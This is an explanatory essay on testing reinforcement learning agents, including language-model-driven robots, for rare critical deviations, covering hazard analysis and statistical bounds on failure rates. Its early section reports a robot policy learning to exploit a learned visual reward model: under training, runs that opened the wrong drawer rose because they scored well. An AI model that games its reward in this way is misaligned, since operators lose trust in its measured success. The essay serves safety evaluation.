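# Testing reinforcement learning agents before use in dangerous settings: estimating how often critical deviations occur

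## What is tested and what counts as a critical deviation

Reinforcement learning trains software by trial and error. An agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts to collect more of it. Engineers use this method to train agents for physical work such as driving, flying drones and handling objects, and they increasingly use language models in the training or control. When one wrong act can injure a person or destroy something irreplaceable, such as the only copy of a dataset on a live computer system, the operator needs to know before release how often such acts will occur. Their frequency is hard to estimate because a reasonably good agent rarely commits them and nobody wants to let them happen just to count them.

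At each moment the agent receives an observation, such as a camera image or the angles of its joints, and chooses an action. The policy is the trained rule that maps observations to actions, now usually a neural network. An episode is one complete run of a task. The training algorithm runs many episodes, adds up the reward in each, and changes the network's parameters to make actions that led to high totals more probable. Training does not distinguish harmless ways of missing reward from dangerous ones unless someone designs the reward to do so. And because the trained policy consists of numerical parameters, nobody can tell by reading them what the agent will do in a situation that hasn't been tried.

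### Where the language model sits

A language model can score the agent's behaviour during training, turn written rules into constraints, make high-level plans for a learned controller to carry out, or act as the policy itself. One system may combine several of these roles, and each introduces its own kind of error.

A reinforcement learning agent needs a reward, but on a real workbench no simulator reports whether a cube is on a block. Developers therefore show the footage and the instruction to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, and use its score as the reward. The model can also write the program that computes the reward, and *Survey on Large Language Model-Enhanced Reinforcement Learning* (2024) counts both uses as reward design. The scores contain mistakes that a person would easily catch. In one example from *RoboReward* (2026), Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google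 model built for robotics, gave five out of five to a run that ended with an object held above a towel and not clearly placed on it.

A policy can learn such mistakes without its success rate falling. In *CriticHack*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a robot policy in simulation to open the middle drawer of a cabinet, using rewards from a learned visual model, and then ran it on a physical arm. Over 120 trials per condition, success rose from 10.8% before training to 17.5% after, but the share of trials in which the robot opened the wrong drawer and failed the task also rose, from 8.3% to 24.2%. When the reward came from the simulator's record of the drawers instead, success reached 20.0% and wrong-drawer failures rose only to 10.0%.

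Training made wrong-drawer runs more common because of how they scored. Training of this kind makes an outcome more frequent when its average score exceeds that of the outcomes it can replace. Most failed runs got nowhere and scored low, while opening the wrong drawer looked like progress and scored higher, so training replaced low-scoring failures with both successes and wrong-drawer runs. The usual check on a reward model missed this. In simulation, a randomly chosen success outscored a randomly chosen failure about 85% of the time, which looks fine, but it outscored a randomly chosen wrong-drawer run only 54% of the time. If the drawers hold reagents, opening the wrong one may be the failure that matters.

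The wording of a goal can also change the score a model gives. *Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (Jeung, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) tested this by having models score fixed robot recordings against paraphrases of the same goal. GPT-5.1 gave the same recording both a failing and a passing score in 15% of cases when only synonyms changed, and in 30% when the paraphrase turned an action into a goal state or the reverse. Two smaller models trained specifically as robot reward models stayed below 12% throughout. This inconsistency also matters wherever a model labels test runs.

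Developers who do not want safety to compete with the task inside one number can keep the two apart. In a constrained Markov decision process, the standard formal setting for this, the agent earns a reward r and incurs a cost c at each step, and training seeks to

maximise E[Σ γᵗ rₜ] subject to E[Σ γᵗ cₜ] ≤ H,

where γ, a number slightly below one, discounts later steps and H is a budget for violations. Somebody must still define c. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints*, proposed to let people write the rules as ordinary sentences, and built a benchmark, HAZARD-WORLD, in which an agent must collect reward while obeying them. Lou, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Free-form Natural Language Constraints and Pre-Trained Language Models*, handed the translation to two language models. One condenses the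 rule. The other converts the condensed rule and a text description of the current scene into vectors, and if the two vectors are similar enough, the cost for that step is 1; otherwise it is 0. The method needs no hand-written cost at any stage, which is its attraction, but a scene description can resemble a rule without breaching it, and a threshold set too high lets real breaches through. A tester who counted violations with the same detector would inherit both mistakes.

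*Learning Natural Language Constraints for Safe Reinforcement Learning of Language Agents* (Chua, Wang and Yao, 2025) reports a very small experiment with an agent in a grid of 25 rooms, which it knew only through sentences giving its position. One room was a danger zone, and after 100 rounds of training the experimenters added another to imitate a spreading fire. The agent learned its constraint from examples of safe and unsafe routes. It averaged 0.83 violations per episode before the change and 1.52 after it. An agent with no constraint averaged 1.76 and 2.59, and one with a correct hand-written constraint averaged 1.10 and 1.86. Results varied too much over the ten trials for the ranking of the learned and hand-written constraints to mean much. A version built on DistilBERT, a small language model, had no violations before or after the change, but it reached the goal safely in only 20%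 of episodes. The same model with the hand-written constraint reached the goal in 90% of episodes with very few violations. An agent that never moves also breaks no rules, so a count of zero violations can only be interpreted together with the success rate. Even with better translation, a policy can stay within the budget H and still break the rule occasionally, because H limits an average.

A language model used as a planner reads an open-ended request and issues short instructions to a learned controller that moves the machine. SayCan and Hi Robot are robot systems of this type. *Large Language Models Transform Organic Synthesis From Reaction Prediction to Automation* (2025) describes CLAIRify, a chemistry system that turns a written procedure into a structured plan and checks the plan with a separate program. CLAIRify has carried out solubility and recrystallisation work on a real robot.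 A planner can order a wrong step that the controller then performs correctly, so testing the controller alone would miss the error.

The planner sends the controller instructions in free text, and controllers can be very sensitive to the wording. In *Rephrase Before You Act*, Watts and Cui (2026) ran the robot model π0.5 in simulation on a task with a stove. It succeeded in 100% of runs when told to "switch on the stove" and in 2% when told to "switch on the hot plate". They searched hundreds of pairs of phrases without correcting for the number of comparisons, so some of the smaller gaps are probably due to chance, but a 98-point gap with 50 runs per phrase is not. Trials with a single wording only measure performance on that wording, so a fair test has to include the sentences that users and planners will send.

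Finally, the language model may itself be the policy. A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction into robot actions, and developers can train it further by reinforcement learning. *Pure Vision Language Action (VLA) Models* (2025) surveys this approach. In *A Vision-Language-Action-Critic Model for Robotic Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a single model alternately produces the actions and the rewards for them. This saves effort, but an error in interpreting the scene could make both the action and its reward wrong.

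A policy of this kind usually draws its output at random. A language model computes a probability for each possible next token (a unit of text or movement) and samples one according to those probabilities. Other robot policies start from a vector of random noise and refine it into a movement. The random draw can affect how often the policy succeeds. *You've Got a Golden Ticket* (2026) replaced the random starting noise of a trained policy with one well-chosen fixed vector, without changing the policy itself. In relative terms, success rose by 18% on a real picking task and by 28% on a piston assembly task.

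### Critical deviations and other bad outcomes

In a hypothetical laboratory, 20 robots together make 500,000 chemical transfers a year. Each transfer starts from a written instruction, and a vision-language-action model, further trained by reinforcement learning, moves the robot's arm. *PREVENT* (2025), on mobile robots in chemistry laboratories, lists hazards including spills, broken glass and contaminated gloves, which can lead to toxic exposure, fire or explosion. It adds that a robot may not detect that it has dropped a vial or gripped a rack with a misplaced vial.

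A critical deviation is an act or omission by the agent that departs from what it was meant to do and causes, or could directly cause, serious or irreversible harm. Each part of this definition either excludes events that a careless count would include or includes events that it would miss.

Most task failures are not critical. A robot that cannot grip a vial, stops, and waits for a technician delays the laboratory by ten minutes. A robot can also complete its task and commit a critical deviation on the way, for example by delivering the right vial but knocking over a bottle of solvent. A tester who looks for deviations only among the failures will miss such cases. Luo and colleagues counted a wrong-object failure only when the task failed, so they separately counted every simulated run in which the wrong drawer opened, whether or not the task succeeded. After training on the learned reward,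 the rate of wrong-object failures was 10.9 percentage points higher, and the rate of runs in which the wrong drawer opened was 15.7 points higher.

How an agent fails also matters more than how many times it fails. *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) tested two vision-language-action models on 90 simulated household tasks outside their fine-tuning set and sorted the failing instructions. In about half, the robot misread a phrase such as "the middle bowl", and in a little under a quarter it picked the wrong object, such as a can when the instruction asked for milk. These mistakes are nuisances with groceries, but the same mistake could start a fire if the robot were handling an oxidiser and a solvent in similar bottles, so the tester has to classify it by what was in the bottle.

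Harm counts as a critical deviation only if some agent with the same sensors, arm and instruction could have prevented it. If a vial with an invisible crack breaks in a correct grip, the accident is not a deviation by the policy. Testers may be tempted to decide after a spill that nothing could have prevented it, so they should write down the criteria before the trials begin. Omissions also count, such as failing to stop pouring when a leak is in plain view.

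A deviation still counts if it happened to do no damage. Suppose the robot empties nitric acid into the bottle for organic waste on a day when the bottle is clean and dry. Nobody is hurt, but only because the bottle happened to be empty, which was not the policy's doing. The same act could have caused harm the day before, when the bottle was half full. Near misses are also more frequent than injuries, so counting them provides more information. The word "directly" limits the count to acts that could lead to harm without a further, independent mistake by someone else. Leaving a stool slightly out of place therefore does not qualify.

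### From hazards to a list of acts to count

To decide whether a recorded run contained a critical deviation, a judge (a person, program or model) needs more specific criteria than a definition. Hazard analysis provides them. The engineer Nancy Leveson developed one method, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), for conventional systems. It treats accidents as failures of control. The analyst names the losses to prevent, then the system states that could lead to them, and then the control actions that could bring about those states.

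The standard method, STPA, assumes that the analyst can divide the controller into parts, which is not possible with a neural network. *Reinforcement Learning Qualification Process (RLQP)* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2025) sets out seven stages, from requirements to use, and includes an adapted version, RL-STPA, among them. RL-STPA divides the mission rather than the policy. The paper's example is a small simulated delivery drone in a forest, whose mission has three phases: take-off and navigation, obstacle avoidance, and descent and landing.

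*RL-STPA* (Senczyszyn, Havens and colleagues, 2026) gives the analysis in detail. It lists four losses: death or injury, damage to property, damage to the drone, and mission failure. Three hazards can lead to these losses: the drone comes closer than 0.25 metres to an obstacle, fails to reach its target, or fails to recover from an excessive manoeuvre. For the obstacle phase, the paper then examines the ways a control action can be unsafe. The same four questions work for the invented laboratory.

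| How the action is unsafe | Drone near an obstacle | Laboratory robot (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| It is missing when needed | No avoidance as the drone nears an obstacle | Pouring continues after a leak comes into view |
| It occurs where it does harm | Avoidance with no obstacle there | Water goes into concentrated acid |
| It comes too early, too late or out of order | Avoidance starts too late to be safe | A vessel opens before its pressure has fallen |
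| It stops too soon or has the wrong strength | The turn is too weak to keep a safe distance | Ten times the intended volume goes in |

Each entry in the right-hand column is an act that a judge can look for in a recording. But some items on an STPA list are not critical deviations. By the definition above, a drone that fails to arrive has committed a task failure, unless someone's life depended on the parcel.

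The drone trials show why testers should list critical deviations before counting them. With one tree and no wind, the drone completed all 20 runs. According to the 2026 paper, it broke the 0.25-metre limit but hit nothing. According to the 2025 slides, it maintained the minimum separation in the baseline condition. Both accounts give a success rate of 100%, so a tester who looked only at successes would not notice that they disagree about whether the drone kept far enough away.

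The success rate fell to 95% in wind of 4.5 metres per second, 55% at 9 and 40% at 18. Senczyszyn and colleagues concluded that the agent was safe to deploy in wind up to 4.5 metres per second with obstacles like those in training. A 95% success rate means about one failure in 20 runs. That may be acceptable for a light drone in an empty forest, but trials on this scale can't be used to estimate failure rates of one in thousands or millions. According to the 2025 slides, retraining with wind raised the success rate at 9 metres per second from 55% to 95%, which is a large improvement but still not evidence about such rare failures.

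STPA uses worst-case reasoning to list what to count, but it was not designed to estimate frequencies. The drone study states that its list may be incomplete.

### The rate

Let x stand for a situation: everything already settled when the episode begins, from the contents of the vials and the lighting to the wording of the instruction. The operating distribution describes how often each kind of situation will arise in intended use, within whatever limits the operator has set on that use. Let f(x) be 1 if the agent commits a critical deviation in situation x and 0 if it does not. The critical-deviation rate is then

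p = E[f(x)],

the average of f over situations drawn from the operating distribution.

This is exact only if the same situation always ends the same way. Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, whose work is the source of the formula, write p = E[c(X, Z)], where c is the 0-or-1 outcome, X is the starting situation and Z gathers up all the randomness of agent and environment during the run. For an agent with a language model inside, it pays to split Z in two:

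p = E[f(x, e, a)],

with e for chance in the physical world (a droplet that clings to the pipette, a slight slip of the gripper) and a for the agent's own random draws. For a given x, averaging over e and a yields the probability of a critical deviation in that situation, and p is the average of those probabilities.

The separation matters because two agents can have the same p and need quite different tests. Suppose one agent always fails in a single situation that makes up a millionth of its work, and another fails once in a million runs whatever the situation. Testers would learn almost nothing about the first agent's fault by repeating one routine transfer a thousand times, because the fault occurs in a different situation. If they do find that situation, the operator can forbid it, but this wouldn't work for the second agent because its failures aren't confined to any one situation.

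Real policies lie somewhere in between. *Residual Modeling Closes the Regression and Generative Policy Gap in Robot Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which a simulated tool-hanging task was run eight times from each of 100 starting states. A policy that samples its actions succeeded in about 76% of runs, and at least one of the eight runs succeeded from every state. Testing each state only once would have shown failures from about a quarter of the states, even though the policy could succeed from all of them.

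A rate also needs an exposure unit, the thing it is counted per: an episode, an operating hour, a mile, a single step. Mixing units is an easy way to be wrong by a factor of a thousand. If the agent has probability p of a critical deviation at each step, and the steps are independent, it gets through T steps cleanly with probability (1 − p)ᵀ, so the rate per episode is

1 − (1 − p)ᵀ.

A critical deviation rate of one in a million per step comes to about one in a thousand per 1,000-step episode if steps are independent. They seldom are. A robot that misreads a label at the start may act on the misreading until the end, so its deviations are concentrated in a few episodes. For an average per-step rate p and episodes of T steps, the fraction of episodes with a deviation lies between p, when every step of an affected episode deviates, and pT. These limits differ by a factor of a thousand here,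 so it is better to count the episodes with deviations directly where possible.

A published violation rate may not be a probability. Chua and colleagues define theirs as the percentage of episodes that enter a danger zone, but several of their values exceed 1, which they explain by repeated violations within an episode. Their figures are therefore average counts per episode, even those below 1, such as 0.83.

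The natural measure for the laboratory is the rate of critical deviations per transfer. The operator tolerates one critical deviation in two years, during which the robots make a million transfers, so the target is one deviation per million transfers. Demonstrating this by trial alone would take millions of faultless transfers. If a transfer consists of 1,000 independent steps, the policy may deviate critically no more than about once in a billion steps. The target is about nine times stricter than the failure rate of the simulated walking figure that Uesato and colleagues tested, which fell over about once in 110,000 episodes, already too rarely for random testing to be practical.

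"One in two years" here means one on average. If deviations occur independently, a fleet that exactly meets the target has about a 37% chance of no deviations in two years and a 26% chance of two or more. An operator who wants to be 95% sure of at most one deviation in that time would need a target of roughly one in 2.8 million.

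## Counting failures in ordinary trials

The most straightforward way to estimate a critical-deviation rate is to run the agent in situations drawn from the operating distribution and count the critical deviations. This method, called direct sampling, requires no knowledge of the policy's internals, but it needs a great many runs, even when no critical deviations occur.

### A clean record

Suppose an agent completes n runs without a critical deviation. If its true rate is p and the runs are independent, the chance of such a record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The upper bound is the rate at which this chance has fallen to 5%. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

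p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n,

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very nearly −3.

For the invented laboratory's target of one critical deviation per million transfers, n is about 3 million. At 500,000 transfers a year, the fleet would have to run for six years without a critical deviation before the operator could show, at 95% confidence, that it met the target for deployment.

Published trials of real robots are usually far smaller. SRT-H, a 2025 surgical robot trained by imitation, succeeded in all eight of its trials. The 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is still 1 − 0.05^(1/8), or about 31%. Eight trials can therefore show that a method works, but not that it rarely fails. The 31% bound applies to critical deviations only if someone checked the eight successful runs for them.

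*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) explains that "95% confidence" means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. It does not mean that the rate has a 95% probability of being below the bound. That claim would require some belief about the rate before the test, which the formula does not include.

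The test is also difficult for good agents to pass. An agent whose rate is exactly one in a million has only a 5% chance of completing 3 million transfers without a critical deviation, and an agent with a tenth of that rate still fails about a quarter of the time. To have a 95% chance of passing, an agent needs a rate about 58 times lower than the target. So an agent that had a single critical deviation in six years would fail the test but might still meet the target.

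The same arithmetic gives the number of runs needed to find a fault. The walking figure of Uesato and colleagues fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester needs about 330,000 random episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a fall. That is more than the 300,000 episodes in which the agent learned to stand.

All of this assumes that the trials resemble intended use. If testers leave out a type of transfer that makes up one ten-thousandth of the work, and the agent always spills during it, the true rate is a hundred times the target, and more trials of the same kind will not reveal this.

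### When some runs fail

If testers see k critical deviations in n runs, the upper bound is the rate at which k or fewer would occur only 5% of the time. It is the value of p that solves

Σᵢ₌₀ᵏ C(n, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ = 0.05,

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the n runs fail. With k = 0 this reduces to the formula for a clean record. Clopper and Pearson published the method in 1934, and statisticians call it exact because it uses the binomial distribution itself. The common shortcut replaces that distribution with a bell curve, which breaks down when failures are few. With no failures at all, the shortcut produces an interval of zero width around zero, as if the tester had proved perfection.

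For the simulated delivery drone, 20 successes in 20 runs without wind give an upper bound of 13.9% on the failure rate. If its 95% success rate in light wind means 19 successes in 20 runs, the upper bound is 21.6%. A two-sided 95% interval for light wind, which allows 2.5% error at each end, would run from 0.13% to 24.9%. Twenty runs per condition are barely enough to distinguish the two conditions.

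Each failure increases the number of transfers needed to support the laboratory's claim. To show a rate below one in a million, the fleet needs a total of 3 million transfers if no critical deviations occur, 4.74 million if one occurs, and 6.30 million if two occur. These totals are valid only if the testers fixed the number of transfers in advance.

### Stopping when the result looks good

In practice, testers look at results as they come in. Suppose they plan for 3 million transfers, see one critical deviation, extend the test to 4.74 million, see another, and extend it again to 6.30 million. At each stage they apply the correct formula for that many runs, and they stop as soon as the bound falls below the target.

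An agent whose rate is exactly at the limit should pass such a test 5% of the time. This rises to 7.6% if testers may extend the test once, and to 9.4% if they may extend it twice. With unlimited extensions, the agent would eventually pass with certainty. Restarting the count after each failure is worse. Each new attempt at 3 million clean transfers has a 5% chance of success, so at least one of 14 attempts is more likely than not to pass, and reporting only the last attempt gives a false bound.

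Sequential tests repair this by allowing for the looks in advance. Abraham Wald developed the standard form in the 1940s. Before the first run, the testers choose p₀, the lowest rate they consider unacceptable, and p₁, a lower rate that they hope the agent achieves. After n runs with k critical deviations, they calculate how much better p₁ explains the record than p₀ does:

L = (p₁/p₀)ᵏ × ((1 − p₁)/(1 − p₀))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

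L starts at 1. Each clean run raises it slightly, and each critical deviation lowers it sharply. If the true rate is p₀ or higher, L does not grow on average, and Jean Ville proved in 1939 that the chance of such a quantity ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. The testers can therefore check L after every run and accept the agent as soon as it reaches 20. Wald's full version also sets a lower limit at which they stop and reject the agent.

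With p₀ at one in a million and p₁ at one in ten million, the laboratory would need the following numbers of transfers.

| Critical deviations so far | Total fixed in advance | Sequential test |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 million | 3.33 million |
| 1 | 4.74 million | 5.89 million |
| 2 | 6.30 million | 8.45 million |
| 3 | 7.75 million | 11.00 million |

If no failures occur, being able to check the results at any time requires about 11% more transfers. That seems worthwhile, since a laboratory that sees a robot spill acid will check the results whatever the protocol says. The increase grows with each failure, partly because p₁ was an optimistic guess.

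### Runs that resemble one another

The formulas so far assume that each run provides independent evidence. But a robot that makes a hundred transfers at the same bench, with the same lighting and arrangement of bottles, is partly repeating one test.

Survey statisticians have a standard correction for this. If testers make m runs in each layout, and the outcomes of two runs in the same layout have a correlation of ρ, then n runs carry about as much information about the average as

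n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent runs. With 10,000 runs in 100 layouts, m is 100. If ρ is 0.1, the divisor is 10.9 and the 10,000 runs are worth about 920. A clean record would then give an upper bound of roughly 0.33% instead of 0.03%.

Even a correlation of 0.1 can have this large an effect. Suppose the agent can fail only in certain bad layouts, and fails in a tenth of its runs there. That alone produces a correlation of about 0.1. A hundred runs in a bad layout would almost certainly include a failure, so a test with no failures is strong evidence that all 100 layouts were good. Up to 3% of all the layouts the robot will meet could still be bad, and since the agent fails in a tenth of its runs in those, the overall failure rate could be as high as 0.3%. Testing ten times as many layouts would lower this limit a great deal, but ten times as many runs in the same 100 layouts would hardly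 lower it, because runs in 100 layouts can never provide more information than 1,000 independent runs.

The outcome of one run can also depend on the run before it, for instance when a gripper stays contaminated or an error remains in a language model's notes. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe this with two unknowns: X, the probability that a run fails, and Λ, the probability that a run fails when the previous one did. Λ equals X if runs are independent and is higher than X if failures cluster. In the Klotz model they use, the chance of n clean runs is roughly e^(−nX(1 − Λ)) when X is small, so the upper bound on X becomes 3/(n(1 − Λ)). If nine in ten failures are followed by another, the laboratory needs 30 million clean transfers to support its claim instead of 3 million.

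A record with no failures gives almost no information about ρ or Λ, since both describe how failures cluster. Testers can estimate them from near misses by assuming that near misses cluster in the same way. It is safer to remove the dependence by testing in many layouts, with few runs in each and a full reset between runs.

### Rates too low to test

In 1993, two papers used this arithmetic to make a general argument about life-critical software. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered systems that must be about as reliable as flight controls, for which the usual requirement is at most one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Showing this with 95% confidence would take 3 billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one machine and 34 years on ten thousand.

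They also ruled out two ways of avoiding this testing. Statistical models that extrapolate from the rate at which engineers find and fix faults still need excessive amounts of testing at this level. Running several separately written programs and letting them vote would lower the failure rate if the programs failed independently, but showing that they do takes as much testing as demonstrating the reliability directly. The same problem arises when another model checks an agent's actions. If both misread the same label, multiplying their error rates greatly underestimates how often they fail together.

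In *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini calculate how likely a system is to keep running without failure, given how long it has already done so. Suppose the assessor starts with no preference for any failure rate over another, and the rate stays constant. After a time t without failure, the chance of surviving a further time s is t/(t + s). Six years without failure therefore give a 50% chance of six more. To be 95% sure of one more year without failure, the assessor would need to have already observed 19.

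Kalra and Paddock of the RAND Corporation applied the classical calculation to self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers were causing about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, so the cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which is three divided by that rate. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. According to Zhao and colleagues, the study also calculated that a car 20% safer than human drivers would need about 5 billion miles of testing, with about 43 deaths expected along the way. Kalra said in Science News' *When it comes to self-driving cars, what’s safe enough?* that anyone who waited for companies to do enough test driving "could wait until the next millennium".

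A large commercial fleet can accumulate 275 million miles in service, but by then the cars are already carrying passengers, and the test was meant to help decide whether they should. The calculation also assumes that the cars, the software and the roads stay the same throughout, but they would change over twelve years.

All three results assume that the evaluator has no reason to trust the system apart from the tests, and a critic can dispute that assumption.

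### Adding evidence from design and verification

Engineers usually have evidence besides the test results. They may have verified an emergency stop, or built ten similar systems and watched them for years. Bayesian inference can combine such knowledge with test results, but in its usual form it requires engineers to assign a probability to every possible failure rate before the test starts. Nobody has knowledge that detailed, so people choose a mathematically convenient distribution. When a test produces no failures, the conclusion depends heavily on that choice.

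Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference, which requires only two statements from the assessor. The first is a confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than an ambitious engineering goal ε. The second is a lower bound on the failure rate, which no real system could beat because some failures, such as burst tyres, happen whatever the software does. Infinitely many prior distributions fit these statements, and the method uses the one that gives the least support to the claim that the failure rate is at most p.

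For a clean record, the least favourable distribution puts probability θ exactly at ε, the worst value that still meets the goal, and the remainder just above p. After n clean miles, the confidence that the rate is at most p is then

(1 − ε)ⁿθ / [(1 − ε)ⁿθ + (1 − p)ⁿ(1 − θ)].

Setting this to 95% and solving for n gives, to a close approximation,

n = ln[19(1 − θ)/θ] / (p − ε).

Zhao and colleagues set p to the human fatality rate and ε, the goal, to a rate a hundred times lower. With 90% prior confidence that the car meets the goal, it needs to drive 69 million miles without a death, a quarter of the RAND figure. With 10% confidence, it needs 476 million. A conventional Bayesian calculation that treats all rates as equally likely gives almost exactly the RAND figure.

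In the favourable case, road testing adds only modestly to the confidence supplied by the prior, which someone else has to justify. A 90% prior gives odds of 9 to 1, and 95% confidence requires odds of 19 to 1, so the 69 million miles of driving only have to multiply the odds by a little over two. With a 95% prior, the formula requires no driving at all.

In the laboratory, with a goal of one critical deviation in 100 million transfers, a 90% prior cuts the test from 3 million clean transfers to about 755,000, or eighteen months. A 10% prior raises it to 5.2 million. The method requires less testing than the classical bound only if the prior is above roughly 49%. If the assessor said 90% when the evidence justified 50%, the true confidence after those eighteen months is 68%, and the assessor could not detect the mistake from the clean record.

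The prior also concerns a requirement that is harder to meet than the target. Establishing even the laboratory's target by testing alone would take 300 million clean transfers, or 600 years of work, so the belief has to come from the structure of the system. Zhao and colleagues accept that engineers cannot prove the design of machine-learning software correct, and suggest relying on a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that stops the vehicle. The assessor would then ask what fraction of similar subsystems, verified in a similar way, turned out to be free of dangerous faults.

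That seems reasonable for hazards that a simple device can detect. An interlock can keep a pressurised vessel shut, but it can't easily detect that the robot has misread an instruction and is pouring the wrong clear liquid into the right flask. Yet θ has to cover every kind of critical deviation, including those that only the policy can prevent. For an agent with no independent protection, even 50% seems hard to justify.

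After a single failure, the method requires far more miles than the classical one. Zhao and colleagues set the floor at one death in 10¹⁵ miles. After a death, the least favourable distribution moves the probability θ from ε down to this floor, where a death is almost impossible, so the death counts heavily against the hypothesis that the car is good. By their formula, the claim that required 69 million miles without a death requires about 1.55 billion miles with one death, compared with about 435 million in the classical calculation. An assessor who adopts the method because it requires fewer miles when there are no deaths should not switch methods after an accident.

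A failure-free record of any length cannot support a claim that the failure rate is below ε, because the assessor has stated no belief about lower rates. The least favourable distribution also depends on the question. One chosen to minimise confidence in a bound may underestimate the expected number of failures, so an assessor who changes the question has to redo the calculation. Zhao and colleagues also warn against extrapolating the falling frequency of disengagements, when a human driver takes over. They consider such trends useful for planning a test programme but not for judging safety.

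Conservative Bayesian inference is most useful when the target is moderate. Suppose the target for a vehicle on a restricted industrial or agricultural site is one failure in 1,000 miles, and there is 90% prior confidence that the vehicle meets a goal ten times stricter. Fewer than 1,000 failure-free miles are then enough, compared with about 3,000 under classical inference. Stricter targets can still require impractical amounts of testing. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) notes that researchers have used conservative Bayesian inference to identify circumstances in which road testing cannot demonstrate the desired reliability.

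### Where target rates come from

Whether testing is feasible depends most on the target, so it matters who set it and for what. *Towards provable probabilistic safety for scalable embodied AI systems* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2025) collects targets for three kinds of machine. The table adds the invented laboratory and shows how much failure-free exposure each target would require at 95% confidence.

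| Machine | Target | Clean exposure required |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft | 10⁻⁹ per flight hour | 3 billion flight hours |
| Self-driving vehicles | 5 × 10⁻⁷ crashes "per population" | Depends on the distance driven per person |
| Manipulation robots | 10⁻⁴ per item | 30,000 items |
| Laboratory robots (invented) | 10⁻⁶ per transfer | 3 million transfers |

He et al. take the aircraft figure from a European certification specification, but its history goes back to Concorde. *AMJ 25.1309*, a European advisory document, gives a historical rate of about one serious accident per million flight hours from operational and airframe causes, roughly 10% of which came from failures of the aircraft's systems. New designs should do no worse, so all such failures together should cause at most one serious accident per ten million flight hours.

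Nobody could check that total until every system had been analysed. According to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), the British authorities therefore assumed that an aircraft had no more than a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and divided the total of one in ten million equally among them. The resulting allowance of one in a billion for each condition is based on a round-number guess at how many conditions there are.

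Manufacturers demonstrate this rate by combining the failure rates of components with an analysis of how those failures could coincide, rather than by flying 3 billion hours. The FAA adds that meeting the rate is not sufficient, and that it is not an accident-rate goal. No single failure may cause a catastrophe, whatever its calculated probability. For systems too complex to test exhaustively, the guidance relies on disciplined development to keep out design errors. A learned policy that can cause a catastrophe with one wrong act, and has no backup to intervene, would break the single-failure rule regardless of its estimated failure rate.

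He and colleagues attribute the figure for vehicles to a survey of 499 people by Liu, Yang and Xu (2019), *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?*. Insurance Journal (2018) reported that the respondents were a convenience sample of residents of Tianjin, China, and that half answered about human drivers and half about self-driving vehicles. They accepted or rejected risks stated as one death per given number of vehicle-kilometres or people. The survey therefore measured attitudes to the risk of death, but He and colleagues present the figure as a crash rate, and crashes are far more common than deaths.

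Liu and colleagues derived two criteria. Their respondents would tolerate self-driving vehicles four to five times as safe as human-driven ones, and half of them hoped for a risk one hundredth of the current one. ASIS's *Risks of the New Ride* gives the current risk as 17.4 deaths per 100,000 drivers, so a hundredfold reduction would be about 1.7 per million. That is more than three times the figure He and colleagues quote, which may rest on a different baseline. Their figure is not an engineering limit but a record of what a group of people in one city said they would accept, which a regulator may well want to know.

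For manipulation robots, He and colleagues cite a 2025 article by Howe and Liu, *How reliable is robotic manipulation in the real world?* Ordinary testing can measure a rate of one failure in 10,000 items. But that rate would mean 50 failures a year at the laboratory, so a target set for task failures can't simply be reused for critical deviations.

The aircraft rules' practice of setting stricter targets for greater harms does carry over. The FAA allows major failure conditions, which may injure people, up to about once per 100,000 flight hours. The limit is once per ten million hours for hazardous conditions, which may kill a few people, and once per billion for catastrophic ones. A laboratory could likewise set one target for ruining an experiment that nobody can repeat and a stricter one for causing an explosion. It would then need to count and bound each kind of failure separately.

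### Proving a bound instead of proving perfection

He and colleagues use their targets to argue that engineers should change what they try to prove. Ideally, engineers would prove that a system never fails in any situation, and mathematical verification can sometimes do this for a simple controller in a simple environment. For a car in a city or a household robot built on a large model, the calculations become too large to carry out, and the approximations that make them manageable treat many safe situations as unsafe. He and colleagues propose proving that the failure rate is below a stated target, then lowering the target as the system improves. They call this provable probabilistic safety.

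Their argument is quite strong. Society already accepts machines that occasionally kill people, if this happens rarely enough, and a proof that failures never happen protects no one if it can't be completed. One of the statistical methods they describe again gives the bound for a record with no failures. If N independent samples are all safe, then ε is an upper bound on the failure rate with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

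Most of the samples would have to come from simulation, and simulation differs from reality. He and colleagues deal with this by adding up the possible errors. The true rate is below the target if

observed failure rate + sampling error + error in modelling the agent + error in modelling its environment < target.

This inequality is correct, and it shows what a simulation result alone leaves out, but its last two terms are hard to estimate. For the laboratory, each would have to be well below one in a million. The modelling errors depend on how the real robot behaves in the rare situations where it fails, and measuring that directly would again require the 3 million transfers. He and colleagues acknowledge that these errors are hard to calculate and suggest ways to estimate them, but they do not carry out such a proof for a complete system. Their claim that the approach is as reliable as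 a proof of no failures therefore seems premature. However, a proof of no failures also relies on a model of the environment, and it is equally worthless if that model is wrong.

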